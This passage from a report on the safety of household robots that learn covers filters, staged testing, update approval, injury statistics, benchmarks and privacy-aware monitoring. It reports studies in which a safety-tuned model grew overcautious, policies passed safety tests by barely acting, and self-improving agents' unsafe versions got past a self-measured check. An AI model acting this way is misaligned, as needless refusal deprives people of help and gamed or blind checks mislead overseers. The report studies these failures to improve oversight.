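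A filter cannot prevent a hazard that nobody specified or that the sensors miss. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to clean a kitchen. The owner assumes that it will not mix bleach with ammonia, which would produce a poisonous gas. Every filter described so far would allow the robot to mix them, provided its arm moved slowly, gently and at a proper distance from everyone. This report's example robot could create a milder hazard of the same kind by tipping the remains of one glass into another, or by putting a glass that held cleaning fluid back among the clean ones.

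Researchers have begun to build safety filters that take into account what objects are. Tsai and colleagues describe one that made a real robot arm move differently depending on whether it held a dry sponge or a cup of water. It also blocked the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove. But the filter can only apply rules about properties it recognises, and some dangerous properties, such as the temperature of a glass, are hard to see. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for simulated household robots, the simulator can represent temperature, but the policies receive only colour images, depth and the robot's own joint positions. A temperature sensor in the gripper would help a robot detect hot objects more than a better language model would.

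Extra safeguards help less if they share a source of information. Tsai and colleagues point out that a planner, a monitor and a controller can all work as designed and still rely on the same outdated picture of the room. For the example robot, this is a reason to give the bumper and the force limit their own sensors instead of having them rely on the cameras.

As robots become more capable, better understanding will surely prevent many accidents, since a robot that understands kitchens will know about bleach. However, a robot that is learning is by definition working at the edge of what it can do. Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot which cannot complete a delivery should still be able to put the drink down safely, so its protection must not depend on the skill that has just failed. That argument is persuasive for speed, force and fallbacks, but weaker for chemicals, because the robot's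 understanding may be the only protection unless the owner keeps them out of its reach.

### What the example robot can enforce now

Whether the maker can enforce a requirement today depends mostly on the information the robot needs to meet it. A robot can measure its own movements very reliably and recognise people and objects fairly reliably, but it is much less reliable at interpreting situations.

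| Requirement | Enforceable now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on hand speed, grip, acceleration and tilt | Yes | The robot measures its own motion and force |
| Practice only over the marked mat | Yes | Joint positions are enough if the base is parked in a fixed place |
| A suitable fallback for each kind of load | Yes, for loads the maker has tested | An unfamiliar load may need a different stop |
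| At most one broken glass a month | Only as an average | Needs a starting policy that already meets the budget |
| Slower movement near the child or the cat | Partly | Detection can fail; treating unseen floor as occupied helps |
| 3 cm between the arm and standing glasses | Partly | Cameras often miss clear glass |
| Glass only on permitted surfaces | Partly | Learning can't change the list, but the robot may misjudge where it is |
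| No object pulled over by a cord or a cloth | Partly | A force limit stops many pulls, but a light glass may fall first |
| A minimum distance from someone who approaches | No | A child can run faster than the arm may retreat |
| No harmful mixtures, and no danger left behind for later | No | The robot would have to understand contents, history and consequences |

A manufacturer can sometimes make a requirement enforceable by replacing a term that needs interpretation with something the robot can measure. For example, it can't enforce "carry no dangerous liquids", but it can have the robot refuse any container that weighs more than it would empty. The robot will then leave many harmless half-full glasses of water on the table for the owner to empty.

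## Deciding when the robot may learn, and showing that it is safe enough

Because the example robot can only partly enforce the limits that depend on what it sees, the maker also has to control where it practises, who is nearby, and which policy it runs at times such as family dinner.

### Five stages of permission

Learning can begin where nobody can get hurt and move closer to the family in stages. Before moving to the next stage, the robot has to pass a test whose pass mark the maker wrote down in advance. The table gives such tests for the example robot and its glasses, with counts chosen by judgement.

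| Stage | Test for moving on | Signs of having moved on too early |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3,000 lifts without breaking a limit, some with a simulated child nearby | On the real arm, the safety filter steps in more often than it did in simulation |
| Laboratory | 300 real lifts in a row without a drop; every fallback tried with a full load | Drops return with unfamiliar glasses or evening light |
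| Empty home | 300 lifts in a row in this flat; the robot stops every time someone opens the door | The family comes home to broken glass, or to a glass in the wrong place |
| Supervised home | 30 days in which the adult never has to step in | The adult starts to hover, or moves glasses out of the robot's way |
| Ordinary use | None; monitoring continues | Close calls increase, or one occurs that the hazard analysis does not cover |

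Testing in simulation is cheap and hurts nobody, but it gives poor estimates of how often a real robot will do something unsafe. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, tested policies on simulated household tasks and repeated some of the tests on a real arm. Across 12 matched settings, with 30 runs each in simulation and in reality, success rates in the two were strongly correlated (0.91), but the rates at which policies broke a safety rule, such as a ban on toppling anything, were almost uncorrelated (0.09). A clean record in simulation is a good reason to try a policy on a real arm, but it doesn't show how often the policy will break safety rules there.

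In the laboratory, Xiao and colleagues required 50 successful pin insertions in a row, which rules out a failure rate above about 6%. That is adequate for pins, but the example robot needs 300 successful lifts in a row to rule out a failure rate above 1%. Its policy should be frozen during the test, and the tester should announce beforehand which lift will count as the first. Otherwise a poor grip could pass after enough attempts. A grip that drops one glass in a hundred will eventually produce a run of 300, on average after about 1,940 lifts, or 39 days of practice at 50 lifts a day.

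In an empty home, the main danger is what the robot leaves behind. For example, if it breaks a glass in the morning, it has to warn the parents before their toddler runs into the kitchen that afternoon.

In the supervised stage, an adult who steps in to prevent accidents can make an unsafe robot look safe. Tsai and colleagues recommend reporting each outside intervention as a rescue and not crediting the robot with preventing the accident. If a parent catches a falling glass, this counts as a failure by the robot even though nothing broke. Thirty days without a rescue, covering 1,800 objects, show with 95% confidence that the robot needs a rescue for fewer than one object in 600.

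A robot can also pass a safety test by doing very little. Before training on the tasks, the policies that Peng and colleagues tested broke no rules in about 80% of runs, but in at least half of those clean runs they never touched a relevant object. Training made one policy, π0, safer when it acted, but it acted so much more often that its overall violation rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8% of runs. An assessor should count only the attempts in which the robot handled a relevant object, and should watch closely when a robot that did little becomes more capable.

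### Three regimes for a robot at home

Once the robot is in ordinary use, its maker can let it learn at any time, let it learn only when no child or animal is present, or freeze its policy and send out updates after testing them centrally.

Letting the robot learn at any time gives the best performance, because it practises on everything it handles, including in the situations it most needs to master, such as a child reaching for the same glass. It also makes safety hardest to show, because each robot soon has its own policy and works only 730 hours a year. Even if that policy then stopped changing, a year without an injury would show only that the robot hurts someone less than once in about 240 hours. The safety case therefore has to rest almost entirely on the fixed limits.

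A robot that learns only when no child or animal is present loses little practice time, since fifty lifts take less than an hour and many flats are empty for longer than that on most days. However, its practice data contain no children. In return, the policy is frozen while the family is home, and the robot can test each new version on the 60 scenes that include a child before the family returns.

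This regime depends on knowing that nobody is there. In the earlier illustration, practice near the family would cause 5 injuries per million hours. The robot would then stay within its target of 0.1 only if someone were present unnoticed for at most 2% of practice time.

Cameras are the obvious way to check whether a person is nearby. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's robotics model halts a humanoid when someone is near and resumes work once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including those where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

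A switch on the kitchen door is a simpler and better solution. An adult puts the cat out, looks under the table, closes the door and presses a button to start the robot. The robot stops if the door opens, and it does not start again until somebody has repeated the check.

A frozen policy with central updates sacrifices the most performance, because the robot can't learn to handle a family's odd-shaped glasses until an update covers them. The loss can be large. In Peng and colleagues' simulated tasks, policies without task-specific training completed almost nothing safely, while training on demonstrations of the same tasks raised safe completion to between 7.5% and 29.8%. A product trained on many homes should start from a better position than that. The advantage of this regime is that evidence of safety is easier to gather. Since every robot runs the same policy, 1,000 robots gather as many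 hours in a day as one robot does in nearly three years, and the maker can test each version before it goes into homes.

For the example robot, a mixture of central updates and learning in the home seems best. Central updates supply the policy. In the kitchen with the door closed, the robot may adjust only its grip force and angle of approach for each type of glass, and it freezes these settings before the door opens. Because only these settings can change, a laboratory can test their extremes in advance.

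### Approving an update

A maker that sends out updates needs a fixed procedure for approving them. The procedure starts with *regression tests*, which repeat every test the old version passed. The new version has to do at least as well in every category, because a better average can hide a worse result in one of them.

In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 examples of safe decisions for robots. Its score on sequences of images rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, and it no longer went ahead in any case that called for restraint. But it also held back in 71.9% of the cases where it could have carried on, up from 47.4%. A robot like that would keep calling the parents over unnecessarily, and they would soon approve its actions without checking.

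Regression tests also need sensors that are not part of the robot. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes simulated robot agents that improve the software they work with. A new version normally had to pass a check before it replaced the old one. Seven test episodes were unsafe, all with improved versions, and six of them came from runs that included the check. The cause was that part of the gripper finger sits 12 mm below the fingertip when the gripper points straight down, but the software reported only the position of the tip. In six episodes, the agent brought the tip to 12 mm above the table, and the finger touched the table as the gripper closed. The original version had no unsafe episodes, though it also grasped less often. A check that relies on the robot's own measurements would miss this kind of error every time, so the maker's test flat should have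 cameras on the walls, force sensors under the table top and a dummy child that registers contact.

After the regression tests, the new policy can run in real homes without control of the motors. It receives the same camera images as the working policy, and the robot records the movements the new policy would have made. The maker counts how often the safety filter would have blocked them, particularly with a child in the room. Nobody is exposed to the new policy, and the trial covers more kitchens than any laboratory could. But the trial can't show what the new policy's movements would have caused. If the new policy would have gripped a glass differently, the recording still shows what happened with the working policy's grip.

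Release should then proceed in steps. Suppose 100 robots run the new version for a week. They handle 42,000 objects and, at a 1% error rate, fumble about 420 of them, give or take 20 by chance. A rise to 1.2% would add 84 fumbles and be easy to detect, unless a few unusual homes account for most of them. If this step includes only homes without small children, a further step should include 100 families with young children who have agreed to take part. Otherwise, robots would first run the new version around toddlers when it reached the whole fleet.

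Rollback means returning to the previous version, which each robot should keep in its own memory. The robot has to put down whatever it is holding before it switches. Rollback does not undo what the faulty version did in the flat, so someone has to go and check. For example, if that version put wine glasses on the low shelf, they will still be there.

Some changes need more than regression tests. The maker should reopen the hazard analysis after any of these:

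- a new chore, kind of object or place to put things
- a different gripper, sensor, speed limit or safety filter
- a change to the reward, because it alters which shortcuts pay
- a change in the household, such as a new baby or a toddler who has learned to climb
- a close call that fits no entry in the existing analysis

### What hours without an injury can prove

Suppose injuries occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which that chance is below 5%, so the upper bound is

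$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that a robot causes fewer than one injury per 100,000 hours, the maker therefore needs 300,000 hours of operation without an injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots working two hours a day accumulates that in 150 days. If one injury occurs during that time, the bound becomes 4.74/$n$, and the fleet needs a total of 474,000 hours, or 237 days, with no second injury.

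One injury per 100,000 hours is still 100 times the example robot's target rate. A fleet that injured people at ten times the target rate would have a 74% chance of getting through the 150 days without an injury. A clean record of that length therefore helps screen out a badly unsafe robot, but it does not distinguish a good robot from a mediocre one.

The calculation also assumes that the maker hears about every injury. If families report only half of them, the fleet needs twice as many hours. The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful too, because most of the risk may lie in a few homes with toddlers. A fleet sold mainly to childless couples would then produce a low estimate of risk that doesn't apply to those homes.

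### Whether the hours still count after an update

If the maker changes the policy every week, 1,000 robots collect only 14,000 hours with each version. That supports an upper bound of one injury in about 4,700 hours, which is 21 times too high. To collect enough hours within a week, the maker would need more than 21,000 robots. With quarterly updates, the robots collect 182,000 hours with each version, which lowers the bound to one injury in about 61,000 hours. This is a good reason to update less often. A maker that wants weekly updates has to argue that evidence from the old versions also applies to the new one.

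The usual argument for a new policy's safety is that the safety filter has not changed, which is convincing only for some harms. A padded hand that cannot exceed 0.07 m/s hits no harder under a new policy. The argument is much weaker if the filter sometimes misses dangerous commands. Suppose it lets through one in 1,000. If the old policy issued a dangerous command every 100 hours and the new one issues one every 10, the filter now lets one through every 10,000 hours instead of every 100,000. The filter may give no protection at all against harm from a glass left within the toddler's reach.

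Peng and colleagues' results count against two other arguments a maker may offer, that the update is small or that the new version performs just like the old one. Two of their policies had almost the same success rate, 32.0% and 31.8%, but their rates of safety violations differed by six percentage points. For another policy, just rewording the instruction eliminated nearly all of its safe completions.

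A good track record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Twenty harmless updates are compatible with a procedure that lets a harmful one through one time in seven. Even a year of weekly updates without a harmful one is compatible with a rate of one in 18.

The most promising argument treats the injury rate as the rate of close calls multiplied by the chance that a close call injures someone. After an update, the maker can measure the rate of close calls again within days. The chance that one injures someone depends largely on things an update can't change, such as the foam on the hand and the 5 cm limit on practice lifts.

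Suppose the 1,000 robots normally drop a glass within a metre of a person 14 times a week. If the count in the first week after an update is again 14, the maker can rule out a rise of more than about 56%. It can then keep counting the hours from before the update as evidence, provided it raises the bound by the same 56%. This works only if a close call is as likely to hurt someone as before. The argument fails if the update leaves the number of drops unchanged but causes more of them to happen beside bare feet. It also fails for any new kind of harm, since the old hours contain no record of it. The argument is sound for small corrections to familiar chores, but an assessor should reject it for any listed change that reopens the hazard analysis.

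### Current tests of household safety

Public benchmarks could supply some of the missing evidence, because a maker can run them on every version. Some show a model a scene and ask for a judgement. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built one of these, ASIMOV-2.0, from NEISS injury reports, and Cui and colleagues' benchmark is another. Others let a policy act in a simulator and check its movements against written rules. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) did this in *SafeManip*, and Peng and colleagues did it later. Tests on real robots are rarer and smaller. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) include some in their benchmark RoboRisk, and *Inspect Robots* (2026) tests whether models refuse unsafe instructions.

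| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV-2.0 (Jindal and colleagues) | 319 written scenes, 287 generated videos, and 164 images that come with a rule such as a weight limit | In September 2025, the best models named the likely injury in over 90% of written scenes; models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of the images |
| EmbodiSafety (Cui and colleagues) | 1,632 decisions about generated scenes, with six possible responses from going ahead to calling a person | Best model, Claude Opus 5.5: 56.1% on single images, 61.5% on sequences |
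| SafeManip (Huang and colleagues) | Seven policies; 90 simulated tasks, 50 runs per policy and task; rules on contact, grip, hygiene and the order of events | Failed runs broke rules 1.7 to 7 times as often per opportunity as successful ones, but successful runs broke them too |
| ManiGuard (Peng and colleagues) | 200 simulated household tasks, each in five versions; over 23,000 runs | 6% to 21% of trained policies' successful runs broke a rule |
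| RoboRisk (Zhu and colleagues) | Six general models and two robot services; 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks | With an added safety layer, four planners reached a harm rate of zero on the physical robot |
| *Inspect Robots* | Six models controlling a two-armed robot; four unsafe instructions | Four models refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials |

Claude Opus 5.5's score of 56% on Cui and colleagues' test is better than it sounds, because the model has to choose the right response, give the right reason and propose a workable action, and most of its errors were on the cautious side. On single images, it went ahead in 4.6% of the cases that called for restraint and interfered in 49.2% of those that did not. A rate of 4.6% is still far too high for a home, because a robot that met ten situations calling for restraint each day would get one wrong about every two days.

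Models are also weak at timing. In ASIMOV-2.0, a model has to find the last moment in a video at which someone could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of that moment in 56% of the videos. Hansen and Xu report that Google's newer Gemini Robotics ER 2 locates key events in videos with an average error of 0.96 seconds, but on a different test.

In July, Parada (2026) introduced a further test, ASIMOV-Agentic, in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the test covers decisions during a task: refusing a task that breaks a limit, triggering a protective stop when a person comes too close, holding back tasks that the policy can't do, and asking for help. These are the right decisions to test, but *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of such benchmarks, finds that none yet measures the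 whole delay between an event and the change in a real robot's movement.

Makers already measure how capable a policy is, but that may not show how safe it is. In the simpler of Huang and colleagues' two simulators, violations per opportunity fell almost in step with rising success. In the more complex one, which simulates kitchens, violations per opportunity tended to rise with success, although five policies are too few to establish a trend. The risk at each opportunity also more than doubled from the shortest tasks to the longest. For plating and serving food, which closely resembles clearing a table, successful runs broke more rules per opportunity (about 0.10) than all runs taken together (about 0.06). Those policies reached the goal through unsafe contact, and a maker that selected for success would have kept them.

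Simulated scenes leave out several things that an assessor of a home robot needs to know. The simulator gives the rule-checking program the exact position of every object, whereas a real robot has to locate a transparent glass with its camera. A run with no violations shows only that the policy broke none of the written rules. Cui and colleagues' scenes come from a video generator, so they contain the hazards that the researchers thought to request. None of these tests shows how a two-year-old reacts to the arm after three months, once the child is used to it and has started hanging toys on it.

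Most tests also start from a tidy scene. Tsai and colleagues propose comparing such tests with *stateful* ones, in which the robot starts from whatever its earlier tasks left behind, such as a wet gripper or a glass near the edge. They would use a simulator to search for conditions under which protection fails, then recreate those conditions in a physical test arena. They also caution against presenting measurements of force or spillage as direct evidence about injuries.

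Tests on real robots resolve some of these doubts, but they involve few trials. Even if a robot completed each of RoboRisk's 13 physical tasks once without causing harm, its harm rate could still be as high as 21%. Benchmarks are therefore most useful for rejecting bad updates. A maker can refuse any version that scores worse than its predecessor, but it cannot convert scores on these tests into injuries per million hours. Once *Inspect Robots* was running, each further model took three to eight hours to test, which is fast enough for a weekly release.

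### Monitoring in use

After release, the fleet becomes the main source of evidence. Little of what the robots record has to leave the home, as the last column of the table shows.

| What the robot records | What it can reveal | What the maker receives |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours, policy version, practice or ordinary work | Rates for each version, and for practice separately | Daily totals |
| Commands that the safety filter blocked or slowed | A policy that has come to rely on its limits | Counts |
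| Hand speed and distance when a person or the cat is near | A gradual drift towards faster movement | A summary for each day |
| Drops, spills and unexpected forces | Close calls | Type, force, and distance to the nearest person |
| Rescues by an adult, refusals and calls for help | Failures that somebody prevented, and excessive caution | Counts |
| Reports from the household | Harm that appears later, such as a glass on the low shelf | The owner's description |

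The fleet in the earlier example has 14 drops near people in a normal week. If the maker investigates whenever the weekly count reaches 22, it will have a false alarm about once in 35 weeks, and it will notice a doubling of the drop rate within the first week almost nine times out of ten. Waiting for injuries instead would take years if they occurred at the target rate.

However, the counts can be misleading. A hundred dropped beakers don't help estimate the chance that the robot will pull over a shelf, so each hazard needs its own count. A count may also be low because the family has given up and put the glasses away. And the robot can't log a close call it didn't notice, such as dropping a glass near a toddler it couldn't see.

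The maker can estimate how many close calls the robots fail to log by asking some households, perhaps 50, to allow complete recording for a month. If reviewers find 100 close calls in the recordings and the robots logged 60, the true number for the fleet is probably about 1.7 times the logged one. Families who agree may be tidier or more careful than most, so the corrected number could still be too low.

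Full recording also intrudes the most on privacy. A camera at table height films meals, arguments, visitors and a child who can't consent. Even from the counts alone, someone could work out when the family is at home. In the other households, the robot can keep its video in its own memory and save only 20 seconds around each event. With three events a day, it would save one minute of video from two hours of work. The maker should see those clips only if the owner releases them, and permission to use them for a safety investigation should not include permission to train on them. Otherwise the parents would have to let the maker train on film of their child to get a fault repaired. Visitors should be able to see when the robot is recording and ask for it to stop.

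Because of these protections, an investigator may lack the video needed to find out why a glass fell. That is acceptable for most close calls. After an injury, the family will usually want the video as much as the maker does, so the robot should prevent its deletion until the owner has decided who may see it. Owners should be free to delete everything else except the counts, which are needed to tell whether an update made the robot's hand move faster near the child.
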